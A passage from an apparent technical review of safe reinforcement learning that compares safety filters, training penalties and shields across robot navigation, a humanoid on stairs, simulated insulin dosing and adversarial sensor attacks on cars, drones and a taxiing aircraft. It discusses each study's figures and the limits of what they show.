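The first part is how far the proposal exceeds the speed limit. The second part grows with the filter's correction but never exceeds 1. With σ = 0.5, the value used in the navigation test, a proposal of 1.0 in the earlier example scores −0.5 − 0.63 = −1.13. A proposal of 0.8 scores −0.3 − 0.30 = −0.60, and anything up to 0.5 scores zero. The penalty therefore resolves the aliasing without rewarding the robot for going slower than necessary.

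The test multiplied this score by 100, so proposing 0.8 would subtract 60 points in a single step. A step at full speed towards the goal added 20 points, and an actual collision subtracted only 1.

In the test, a simulated robot had to cross a square area to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The start, goal and obstacles were in new random positions each time. Yang and colleagues trained four policies and measured how often each reached the goal in 1,000 random environments.

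| Training | Goal reached with the filter | Goal reached without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

With the filter on, the two policies that trained behind it look the same. Without it, the filter-only policy failed in most environments and did worse than even the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty. The policy trained with neither still lost a point for every collision in training, while the filter-only policy rarely lost that point because the filter protected it from collisions.

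The agents seem to have learned the rule almost entirely from the penalty. It raised their success rate without a filter from 51.4% to 91.9%, and adding the filter to the training raised this only to 92.7%. With 1,000 test environments, a difference of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. However, the agents that trained with the filter learned faster and avoided collisions while they were learning.

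The combination had a clearer advantage when the robot's motion was unpredictable. Yang and colleagues repeated the training with random disturbances to the robot's velocity, typically a fifth of its maximum speed. The policy trained with both methods reached the goal in 99.0% of environments with the filter and 91.7% without it, compared with 87.6% for the penalty-only policy. The 4.1-point gap between the last two figures is too large to be explained by the choice of test environments, but there is only one success rate for each kind of training, and another training run might give a different gap. The disturbances were also part of the training, so this result shows only that the policy can handle the kind of disturbance it was trained on.

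Yang and colleagues are partly right to conclude that their method "internalizes the safety constraints in the learned policy." Removing the filter harmed this policy far less than it harmed the filter-only policy, but the success rate still fell by about six points, and failures rose about sevenfold, from 10 in every 1,000 environments to 73. Since a filter affects only the runs in which it corrects something, the policy must still have been proposing unsafe actions in at least some of the environments where it now failed.

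The success rate is also an indirect measure of safety. A robot that stops in front of an obstacle until time runs out fails without breaking any rule. A robot that approaches an obstacle at 0.8 when the limit is 0.5, then swerves and reaches the goal, counts as a success even though it broke the rule it was trained to keep. The 73 failures may therefore not all be collisions, and the 927 successes may include many violations of the speed limit. Counting the proposals that exceeded the limit, as Markgraf and colleagues counted corrections, would test the claim more directly.

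### The humanoid on the stairs

Yang and colleagues then applied the method to a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. The policy controlled the 12 joints of its lower body, sending commands 50 times a second. They trained it entirely in simulation and ran it on the real robot without further training or a filter. They left out the filter partly because an explicit filter is hard to run on a humanoid, which has little computing power to spare and noisy estimates of its own position and surroundings.

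In the obstacle test, h was the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle, with both treated as cylinders. A camera located the obstacles. When the operator's command would have sent the robot into an obstacle, the robot changed its velocity and went around it.

For stairs, the typical accident is catching a toe on the next step, so h was the horizontal distance from the moving foot to the face of that step. The robot had no camera view of the stairs and had to judge them from the positions and movements of its joints. It climbed wooden stairs with steps 14 centimetres high and two outdoor concrete staircases. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, on which a robot using a policy trained without the method caught its feet and stumbled.

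These trials show that a policy trained this way can work on a real, complicated machine, but they give little evidence of how reliable it is. Yang and colleagues present them as individual demonstrations and report no success rates. They compared the combined method only with ordinary training, so the trials can't show whether the filter contributed anything beyond the penalty. For the stair trials, they also changed the reward for lifting the feet and added a penalty for foot force. If the comparison policy lacked those changes, they may explain part of the difference.

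Gadipudi and colleagues recorded collisions with three robots, which is another reason for caution. A robot surrounded by other moving robots faces a much wider range of dangers than a single robot avoiding fixed obstacles, so a policy that has learned to avoid fixed obstacles may not have learned to avoid moving robots.

### Keeping the same filter for good

If a trained policy still needs its filter for the last few per cent, the designer could keep the filter permanently. Two papers from 2026 do this. They use the same filter in training and in deployment, and they don't penalize the policy when the filter corrects it.

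*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* provides the theory for a single agent. A filter that blocks only unsafe actions leaves every safe policy unchanged, so an agent training with it can still learn the best safe policy, and no unsafe policy can score higher. The paper proves that ordinary learning algorithms keep their usual convergence properties in this filtered environment. In simulated safety tasks, its agents had no violations during training, and their final scores matched or exceeded those of agents without a filter.

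The proof requires the filter to be permissive enough. With α = 1, the filter in the earlier example blocks an approach at 0.8 metres per second from half a metre away, even if the robot's brakes are good enough to make it safe. The agent can therefore never learn a route that depends on such an approach. Raising α to 2 would allow it by raising the limit at that distance to 1.0 metres per second, but the robot would then come closer to obstacles at higher speeds, and errors in the model would matter more.

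The filter makes proposals of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 equivalent. This aliasing doesn't affect the theorem because the filter is always on, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the optimum in a reasonable time. Markgraf and colleagues also kept their filter on, and their drone policy scored better with a penalty than without one.

*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the idea to competing robots. The researchers first train the filter, using a simulated opponent whose only aim is to make the robot fall, collide or leave the field. This produces a network that evaluates whether an action is safe against the worst the opponent could do, and a fallback policy focused on staying safe. In use, the filter searches for a safe action close to the proposed one and switches to the fallback policy if it finds none. The researchers then train the policies that play the game, with the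 filter always active. These policies receive no information about the filter and have to learn its effects by playing.

The paper proves that, with perfect filters, this training gives up no performance that a safe player could have achieved. Suppose two players behind their filters are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If one of them could do better with another safe strategy, a perfect filter would let that strategy through unchanged. The player could then gain by using it in the filtered game, so the pair would not have been in equilibrium. The proof assumes that both players act safely. The simulated tournament was harder because it included reckless opponents without filters. The strongest opponent there had a net advantage over the new policy, measured as the share of games won minus the share lost, of 11%. Each of the eight other methods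 faced an opponent with a net advantage of between 54% and 75%.

Another test pitted real four-legged robots against a person whose tactics they had not encountered in training. Each robot played both attacker, trying to reach a line before time ran out, and defender, trying to keep the person from doing so. The table gives results out of ten trials in each role for each robot, of which only the first had a filter.

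| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks without a violation | Defences that succeeded | Defences without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent filter | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Episode ends at a violation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Adjustable penalty (λ) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Cost limit on each policy update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

This experiment directly compared trained-in rules with a permanent filter in an unfamiliar situation, and the filter did better. With ten trials per role, its lead over the second method is only one or two trials in each column, but its lead over both penalty-trained robots is much larger. The person also ran faster against the filtered robot than against any of the others, so the filtered robot probably had the hardest opponent. The only perfect safety record was that of a defender that wandered across the field and never stopped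 anyone. Even the filtered robot broke a rule in 3 of its 20 trials.

A developer can train a robot with a penalty and also keep a filter on it permanently. In Yang and colleagues' navigation test, adding the penalty made almost no difference while the filter was running (99.0% against 98.8%). If the filter had failed, the robot would have reached the goal in 93% of environments with the penalty and 39% without it. On a task like that one, a developer who intends to keep the filter can add the penalty to protect against filter failure with little effect on normal performance. On Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task, a heavy penalty would have reduced performance in normal operation without making the policy any less dependent on its filter.

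## Insulin advice for patients not seen in training

The robots in the previous section mostly ran in arenas that resembled their training arenas. A trained policy can fail even when the change is simple. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) trained a neural network to move a cart to the right while keeping a pole balanced on it, within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. The policy was 100% safe in tests of 200 steps, the length of its training runs. In tests of 1,000 steps, it still moved the cart well, but its safety score fell almost to zero.

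Bastani's remedy, model predictive shielding, simulates the policy's next action and then a backup policy meant to bring the cart to rest with the pole upright. If the backup succeeds in the simulation, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The shielded cart was 100% safe in both tests. However, the shield used the exact equations of motion, so its model remained just as accurate in the longer runs.

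Nobody has equations that exactly describe the body of a person with diabetes. In type 1 diabetes the body makes no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and in type 2 it makes some but responds to it weakly. Too much insulin can make a patient lose consciousness, while long periods of high glucose damage nerves and blood vessels. The right dose for one person can be dangerous for another. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested what happens when a policy trained on one simulated patient advises others. The same policies advise the same new patients with and without a shield, which makes the comparison unusually direct.

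### One training patient per group

The simulator belongs to the UVA/Padova family, whose equations model how food moves through the gut and how insulin moves from under the skin into the blood. Its 30 virtual patients are 10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults. Each patient appears in three versions: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one.

Every five minutes the agent receives 14 numbers, including the glucose sensor's reading and trend, the insulin still active in the body and the time until the next scheduled meal. It then recommends a dose of insulin and an amount of carbohydrate, either of which can be zero. It does not control the pump's steady background insulin. The agent receives no direct information about how strongly the patient responds to insulin or how quickly they absorb food.

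Kwon and colleagues trained a separate policy for each combination of age group and diabetes type, using only patient 1 from each group. Each policy trained for 5 million steps, or about 47 years of simulated life, in one-day episodes. The policies then advised patients 2 to 10 for seven days each, with no further training.

The team compared eight algorithms for training under a cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian penalizes cost using the adjustable weight λ. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each policy update to keep the estimated cost within the limit. The other six are variations on penalizing the cost or correcting the updates.

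The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Variability is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean. The third measure, the risk index, is the average over time of

r = 10 · [1.509 · ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

where G is glucose in mg/dL. The formula gives zero at about 112 and 7.7 at both ends of the target range. Outside the range it treats low glucose as more dangerous than high glucose. A reading of 54 scores 18.5, the same as a reading of 232, so falling 16 below the range counts as much as rising 52 above it.

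### What the policies lost with new patients

The table shows the results without the shield, averaged over age groups and diabetes types.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
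| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range with new patients. For CPO, this meant two and a half more hours a day outside the range. All seven met Kwon and colleagues' safety standards with the training patients, keeping time in range above 80% and the risk index below 5, but none met either standard with new patients. PCPO's time in range did not fall, because it had never learned to control its training patient's glucose. Kwon and colleagues call the difference in performance between training and new patients the safety generalization gap.

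The longer test doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the evaluation on training patients also lasted seven days. The gap's exact size is less certain. The detailed results for new patients, averaged across the three diabetes types, are 80.0% for CPO and 78.8% for PPO-Lagrangian, which would make the gap about 7 points for both.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity, because patients 2 to 10 may be harder to treat than patient 1. Training a policy on each of them and testing it on the same patient would have settled this, but the benchmark does not include that comparison.

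These figures also don't show directly that the policies broke the constraint they trained under, which was a total cost of at most 100 per simulated day. Under the published formula, glucose that stayed at 64 mg/dL all day would cost about 91, within the limit, though time in range would be zero. Training still pushed the policies to do better than that, because the reward also rose when an action lowered the predicted risk. Safety and performance are therefore nearly the same thing in this task, and a fall in time in range may mean that a policy is less skilled with the new patient rather than that it has traded safety for reward.

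The gap appeared even though the simulator applies some filters to the "unshielded" policies too. It rejects insulin when the sensor reads below 70, blocks most meals when the reading is above 200, and requires at least an hour between doses.

### A shield that forecasts blood glucose

The shield of Kwon and colleagues adjusts the policy's recommendations without retraining it. What it does depends on the current glucose level.

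| Glucose now | Action of the shield |
|---|---|
| Below 60 mg/dL | Pushes the policy towards a rescue snack, such as 15 grams of carbohydrate, and against any insulin |
| 60 to 80 mg/dL | Makes no forecasts and leaves the decision to the policy |
| 80 mg/dL or above | Forecasts the effect of likely actions and penalizes the risky ones |

The shield pairs each of the insulin doses that the policy rates most highly with every possible meal size. For each pair, a trained predictor forecasts how the patient's glucose would change. The shield penalizes a pair if the forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold somewhat below 180. Suppose glucose is 120 and the policy favours one unit of insulin without food. If the forecast falls to 74, the shield penalizes that option. With a snack, the forecast for the same dose might fall only to 92, which would avoid the penalty. If no forecast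 crosses either threshold, the policy's probabilities don't change.

The predictor has to work for patients who react differently to insulin. It combines the forecasts of several networks, using weights fitted to the patient's recent data. In a simplified case with two networks, one predicts that a dose will lower glucose by 40 and the other by 10. If the patient's glucose actually falls by 25, equal weights fit best. If the networks then predict falls of 80 and 20 for a larger dose, the combined forecast is a fall of 50. The real calculation fits the weights to many stretches of past data by least squares, without retraining the networks.

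### The theorem and the built system

The 80 mg/dL threshold is the clinical limit of 70 plus a margin of 10 for forecasting errors. Kwon and colleagues prove that such a margin gives a safety guarantee. Let ε be the margin, and suppose that with probability at least 1 − α the predictor never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the forecast period. If the shield permits only actions whose lowest forecast is at least 70 + ε, then

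P(glucose stays at or above 70) ≥ 1 − α

for any permitted action. The proof is short. If the lowest forecast is 83 and the forecast is at most 10 too high, true glucose cannot fall below 73.

The proof limits how often the shield passes an action that then causes low glucose, but it doesn't limit the share of passed actions that are unsafe. If a certain dose always causes low glucose and the predictor misses this 5% of the time, the dose is harmful every time the shield passes it.

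The system that Kwon and colleagues built differs from the theorem in several ways. The theorem assumes that the shield blocks risky actions, but their shield only makes them less likely. It adds a negative penalty β to the logarithm of a risky action's probability, which multiplies the probability by e^β, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. They set β to −5, −10 or −15, depending on the algorithm. With β = −5, the multiplier is 0.0067. If the other actions are safe, a risky action's probability drops from 60% to about 1%, but a probability of 99% drops only to 40%. With β = −15, the same 99% drops to about 0.003%.

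Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the shield makes no forecasts. Kwon and colleagues found that small amounts of noise near the boundary led to repeated, unnecessary rescue snacks, so they let the policy, which controls glucose more smoothly, handle this range. The theorem therefore does not cover a patient whose glucose is at 78 and falling, and the simulator's own rule stops insulin only below 70.

The forecast is probably the weakest part of the method. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at 10 mg/dL, roughly twice the predictor's typical error of 4.4 in their main test. In a separate test on what they call unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, and it exceeded the margin in five of the nine groups. Only overestimates matter for the theorem, and these averages include underestimates. But with an average error of 30,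 either the predictor often overestimates by more than 10 or nearly all its errors are underestimates. Kwon and colleagues don't report α, so the theorem doesn't establish how safe their patients were, and the evidence for the shield has to come from the simulations.

### Results with the shield on

The largest improvements were in type 2 diabetes with a pump. The shield raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 14.15 percentage points to 92.95%, and CPO's by 13.54 points to 95.05%. In type 1 diabetes, the gains were 8.05 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 4.70 for CPO. Averaged over the three diabetes types, both shielded policies did about as well with new patients as the unshielded ones had with their training patients.

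Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield with fixed rules, modelled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. It forces a rescue snack when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, stops insulin below 100 if glucose is falling, and forces a corrective dose above 250 unless a lot of insulin is still active. The next table compares the two shields on PPO-Lagrangian. It comes from a more detailed breakdown, whose overall figures differ slightly from those above.

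| Patients and shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, no shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| Type 1, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Type 1, forecasts | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Type 2 with pump, no shield | 80.1% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Type 2 with pump, fixed rules | 72.6% | 3.7% | 10.4% |
| Type 2 with pump, forecasts | 93.6% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
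| Type 2 without pump, no shield | 77.6% | 17.4% | 0.3% |
| Type 2 without pump, fixed rules | 76.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Type 2 without pump, forecasts | 81.8% | 9.4% | 1.8% |

The fixed rules lowered time in range and raised the risk index for all three types. A forced snack sends glucose up, a forced dose brings it down too far, and another snack follows. The rules did prevent lows, which are the more urgent danger. Patients without a pump had fewer than half as many lows under the fixed rules as under the forecasting shield. The rules reduced the hazard they mainly target but caused another, so a filter can enforce its own rule correctly and still make a patient worse off.

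The forecasting shield did little for weak policies because it can only choose among actions that the policy already considers likely. It changed PCPO's time in range by −0.1 to +2.9 points. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, it also made glucose more variable under three algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, where variability rose by 4.4 points. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the rescue snacks cause sharp rises in glucose, which they consider an acceptable trade-off for avoiding severe lows.

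The size of the gains is uncertain because each figure comes from at most three training runs. In a later stress test, Kwon and colleagues reran the shield with several penalty strengths and reported the best one for each algorithm. Averaged over diabetes types, CPO gained 3.5 points and PPO-Lagrangian 5.6, compared with 7.8 and 8.9 in the main results. The gains changed little when simulated patients followed only half of the advice, at 3.6 and 5.0 points. The shield made the PPO-Lagrangian simulations about 40 times slower, but an insulin adviser has five minutes for each decision.

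### Whether the comparison is fair

The shield's predictor fits its weights to each new patient's recent glucose data, while the policy applies what it learned from patient 1 without adapting. A fairer comparison would use a policy that also adapts, or one trained on many patients. Kwon and colleagues trained the policy on one patient to represent a setting where data are scarce, but they did not clearly hold the predictor to the same restriction. They trained it on 15 days of simulated data from each age group and don't specify which patients those data came from.

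If the data included patients 2 to 10, the shield already contained information about the people it was tested on. The forecasting errors give some reason to suspect this. The average error was 2.8 mg/dL in the main test, which used five further days from each age group, and 8 to 30 mg/dL in the test on unseen patients. The error could be so much lower in the main test because it used the same patients as the training data, but the two tests may also differ in other ways.

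Personal adaptation probably explains little of the shield's success. Kwon and colleagues found that adapting the forecasts to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10%, compared with using one set of weights for everyone with the same diabetes type. But that comparison probably understates the value of adaptation, because the shared weights were an average over the test patients.

Some of the shield's benefit may not come from forecasting. When glucose is between 70 and 180, a separate fixed rule in the shield discourages every dose setting except the two smallest, one of which is zero. No experiment tested this rule alone. Kwon and colleagues also tuned the strength of the shield's penalties for each algorithm, whereas the competing fixed-rule shield used preset thresholds. They report no results with the shield for the training patients. If the shield would have helped those patients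 just as much, it is a general improvement to the controller rather than a specific remedy for unfamiliar patients.

On their conference poster, Kwon and colleagues conclude that "Safe RL needs test-time safety checks" (RL is reinforcement learning). The results support this fairly well for a policy trained on a single patient, but they provide much less evidence about a policy trained on a varied population, which is what a developer with more data would use.

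### Robots with hidden changes in gravity and friction

An earlier study gave the policy a better chance of coping with new conditions. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to do tasks such as reaching a goal or pushing an object without entering hazards. In every training episode, they multiplied gravity, friction, mass and other properties by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. In the tests, they used factors from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles.

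As in the diabetes system, a predictor mixes several learned forecasts to fit recent data. Here both the policy and the shield receive the mixing weights, so both can adapt to a heavier robot or a slippery floor. The competing policies received the true values of the hidden properties but still did worse when the properties varied than when they stayed fixed, so information about the change was not enough to keep a policy safe. In the tests, though, the true values were themselves unfamiliar inputs, because a network trained on factors up to 1.7 has not been trained on 2.5.

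The shield samples several actions from the policy and gives each a score:

predicted distance from danger − 2Γ

where Γ is an allowance for prediction error. It counts twice because the predictor can be wrong about both the robot and the obstacle. The robot takes one of the best-scoring actions with a positive score or, if there are none, the action with the highest score. Unlike the fixed 10 mg/dL margin in the diabetes system, Γ changes with recent errors. If the predicted distance is 0.10 metres and Γ is 0.03, the score is 0.04 and the action passes. If the predictor starts making larger errors and Γ grows to 0.06, the score is −0.02 and the same action fails.

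Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues prove a limit on the long-run share of steps with a violation:

cost rate ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here δ is how often the prediction error exceeds Γ, and ε is how often the shield finds no safe action. The target for δ was 2%. The limit on the cost rate is then 2% if the shield always finds a safe action, and 6.9% if it finds none in 5% of steps. This guarantee is loose for these tasks, because a standard penalty-trained policy without the shield had cost rates between 0.6% and 2.5% during training.

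The method also adds a new training penalty, which lowers the score of actions close to ones with high expected cost. The penalty is capped, which makes it easier to tune than λ. In the tests outside the training range, using the penalty and shield together balanced reward and safety most consistently, while either one alone did somewhat less well. These results favour using both, but the study presents them only as charts, with three training runs per method.

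The figures from training are more mixed. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues tested four versions of the shield, which sampled different numbers of actions, on eight combinations of robot and task. With the penalty and the shield together, the cost rate was lower than the standard policy's in 19 of the 32 cases. The largest improvement came from adding their method to PPO-Lagrangian on a task where a robot circles inside a boundary. The cost rate fell from 13.4% to 2.2% with the new penalty alone, and was between 2.0% and 4.3% with the shield as well, so nearly all of the improvement on that task came from training. The robot was trained under many conditions, whereas each insulin policy was trained on one patient, which may be why the insulin policies gained more from a shield.

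## Robots and aircraft with altered sensor readings

New patients or slippery floors can make a policy break its rule by chance, but an attacker who can alter an agent's sensor readings can search for the errors that do the most harm. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of how such attacks affect penalty-trained agents. In its setting, the attacker can shift each number in the agent's observation by at most ε. The robot's true position and speed stay the same, but the policy chooses its action from the altered numbers.

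### Why the best policy has no margin

Liu and colleagues consider tasks in which some unsafe policy earns more reward than any policy within the cost limit. They prove that the best permitted policy in such a task uses up the whole limit. For example, suppose the limit is 25, a safe policy has a cost of 15 and a reward of 500, and an unsafe policy has a cost of 65 and a reward of 600. An agent could follow the unsafe policy in a random 20% of episodes and the safe one in the rest. Its average cost would be 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 65 = 25, which the limit allows, and its average reward would be 520, which is more than the safe policy earns. Mixing in the unsafe policy this way improves any policy that leaves part of the limit unused. Because the best permitted policy is already at the limit, any alteration to the sensor readings that raises its average cost breaks the constraint.

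Trained networks only approximate this optimum, and the ones Liu and colleagues attacked had costs close to zero in normal use. But training still pushes them toward it. In the "Run" tasks, a simulated robot earns more reward the faster it goes, and incurs a cost if it exceeds a speed limit or leaves a corridor. A car that drives just below the speed limit can avoid any cost, but it has almost no margin for error.

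Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the harm from altering a single observation. The harm grows with the size of the alteration and with how sharply the policy's choice of action changes when its input changes:

extra expected cost ≤ 2Lε · (pC + γC/(1 − γ))

Here L measures how sharply the policy reacts to changes in its sensor readings, C is the highest cost of one step, and p is the highest probability that any available action leads straight into an unsafe state. The discount γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. Liu and colleagues read the p term as a reason to keep a safe distance from danger. But with C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bracket comes to p + 99. The p term hardly matters because the bound allows for one bad action leading to a violation at every later step. L is more useful to a designer, since halving it halves the bound, though a policy with L = 0 would take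 the same action whatever its sensors showed.

### A speeding car with a better score

Liu and colleagues built two attacks that use the agent's own critics for reward and cost. The maximum-cost attack searches the permitted range for the reading that leads the policy to the action with the highest estimated cost. The maximum-reward attack searches for the highest estimated reward instead. This can also make the agent unsafe, because a policy that already earns the most reward possible within the cost limit can earn more only by exceeding it.

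The table shows the results for a car in the Run task with ε = 0.05, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Reward, no attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, maximum-cost attack | Cost, maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 561 | 0.16 | 184 | 184 |
| Penalty, random errors in readings | 557 | 0 | 184 | 184 |
| Penalty, smoothed policy | 534 | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| Penalty, maximum-cost attack | 506 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
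| Penalty, maximum-reward attack | 498 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Under either attack, the reward of the ordinary penalty-trained car rose from 561 to 625 because the car was speeding and the task rewards speed. A developer who monitored only the task score would have seen an improvement. Even a separate count of violations would not show the speeding if the car calculated it from the altered readings, so the developer would need an independent measurement of the true speed.

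The failure sometimes shows in the reward. When a drone had to fly in a circle without leaving a safe region, the maximum-cost attack cut its reward from 707 to 153, which would be hard to overlook. An older attack, which chooses the reading that changes the policy's action most, also lowered rewards but often did little to reduce safety. On one task it caused fewer violations than random errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot performing badly may stay away from the dangerous areas.

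Random errors in the readings during training did not protect the car, probably because they push its speed up as often as down, while an attacker can push it up at every step. Training against the attacks worked much better. An attacker alters the readings throughout training, and the usual penalty method adjusts the policy until its safety violations are acceptably low despite the alterations. Liu and colleagues increased ε gradually so that the agent would not become too cautious early on.

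This training reduced the car's normal reward by about a tenth and the circling drone's by about half. The protection was sometimes incomplete. A drone trained against the maximum-cost attack on the Run task still had a cost of 13 under the maximum-reward attack, compared with 79 for the drone without this training. All of these tests used the same ε as the training.

### Attacks the training did not include

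Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, took agents trained against the maximum-cost attack and tested them against an attack whose alterations build up over the episode. In two tasks with a rolling ball, the cost rose from 4.6 to 29.3 and from 8.6 to 25.3. In two tasks with a car, it barely changed. Xu and colleagues' own training method was designed for attacks that build up. In all four tasks, it led to a lower cost than maximum-cost training under such an attack, but a higher cost under the maximum-cost attack.

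*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests policies that Liu and colleagues had released against a different attacker and a larger attack. The attacker has no access to the policy or its critics. It builds substitute models using 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a simulator to practise in. Fan and colleagues set ε to 0.10, twice the value used in the car's training and four times the value used in the drone's. The table gives the average cost per episode of at most 300 steps.

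| Training | Car, circle | Drone, circle | Drone, run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Penalty, random errors in readings | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Penalty, maximum-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Penalty, maximum-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Penalty, smoothed using the maximum-cost attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Training against attacks now gave little protection, and on the drone's Run task the policies with this training did worse than the one without it. The smoothed policy did far better. Smoothing penalizes the policy during training for acting differently on true and altered readings, which directly reduces L in the bound. Liu and colleagues had found smoothing less reliable than training against attacks at smaller values of ε, so the ranking seems to depend on the attack. It may also be due to chance, because Fan and colleagues tested only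 one policy of each kind on each task. On the drone's Run task, smoothing also reduced the reward without an attack from 1,137 to 553.

Keeping a margin from the limit also helped. Some policies trained with the FOCOPS algorithm for the car's Run task drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less reward. They had no violations at ε = 0.10, and at ε = 0.20 their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster policy. This fits the argument that operating close to the limit makes a policy fragile.

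Fan and colleagues also attacked a small real robot driving on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, none of 5 runs with random errors of the same size, and none of 20 runs without an attack. The attack altered the numbers that the robot's software had extracted from the camera image. It would probably be harder to produce the same effect by changing the scene in front of the camera.

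### Filters that depend on the same sensors

Altered readings can mislead a filter too, as with the water tank and its false gauge. One of the controllers that Fan and colleagues attacked drove a simulated car and included a speed filter. At the largest attack size, the average number of speeding steps per episode rose from 0.01 to 11.93, while the reward fell by only 4%. Fan and colleagues didn't run the controller without its filter, so the filter may still have prevented many violations.

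In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) showed the problem on a real drone. The drone had to stay inside a square that extended 3 metres from the centre in each direction, on a route whose corners were only 20 centimetres inside the boundary. Its filter limited how fast it could approach the boundary, like the control barrier filter used for the humanoid robot. The researchers then altered one of the position readings in four ways: they fixed it at 2.5 metres, added noise, multiplied it by 0.25, or added 1.5 metres. The drone left the square in every case except when they added noise. Multiplying by 0.25, for example, turns a position of 2.8 metres into 0.7, where the drone would have plenty of room to accelerate outwards.

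The remedy requires duplicate readings. The drone has eight readings, two each for its position and velocity in both horizontal directions, and the filter is designed for an attacker who controls at most one. It leaves out each reading in turn and checks whether the other seven fit the drone's recent motion. Every set that fits implies a possible position. The filter then permits only commands that are safe for all the possible positions, and if no command is, it orders the drone to stop.

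With this filter, the drone returned to the square and stayed there under all four attacks. A reading fixed at 2.5 metres soon contradicts the drone's measured velocity, so the filter can discard it. But a reading that is always 1.5 metres too high fits the motion as well as the true one does, so the filter has to allow for both possibilities. This is probably why the drone kept further from one side of the square in that test.

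This protection depends on the duplicate readings being independent. In the flight tests, the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, and Tan and colleagues altered one of the two in software. An attacker who corrupted the original before it was copied would have changed both at once, which the filter is not designed to handle. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns of this kind of "common-mode failure" in systems whose parts share data and internal representations.

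### Checking every state the image could mean

An aircraft that steers by a single camera has no second reading to compare with the first. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) presents a filter for this case. The filter uses the possibly altered image but assumes the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε.

Before the aircraft moves, an algorithm calculates the positions and headings from which the aircraft can stay on the runway despite the worst disturbances, as is done for a shield. During operation, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position from each image. A verification program calculates the lowest and highest estimates the network could produce for any image within ε of the one received. The true image must be within ε of the received one, so widening this range of estimates by the network's ordinary error gives a range that contains the true position.

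Suppose the runway extends 10 metres from its centre line and the network estimates that the aircraft is 7 metres to the left of that line. If the verified range is 6 to 9 metres and the network's ordinary error is at most 0.5 metres, the true position is between 5.5 and 9.5 metres. The filter permits a steering command only if it would be safe from every position in that range. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the command whose worst-case result is best.

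Sometimes no command is safe from every position in the range. The guarantee can still hold, because some command is safe from the aircraft's true position. If all the dangerous positions are near the left edge, turning right helps in every case, so the hardest right turn is at least as safe as whatever turn the true position requires. This argument fails if the range is so wide that the aircraft could be near either edge.

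Rober and colleagues tested the filter in a flight simulator. The aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second, and the images were only 8 × 16 pixels. A simple formula converted the aircraft's estimated position and heading into steering commands. An attack with ε = 0.021 drove the unfiltered aircraft off the runway, but with the filter it stayed on from the same starting point. For about 3 metres, the range of possible positions extended past the runway's edge, and the filter commanded a maximum right turn.

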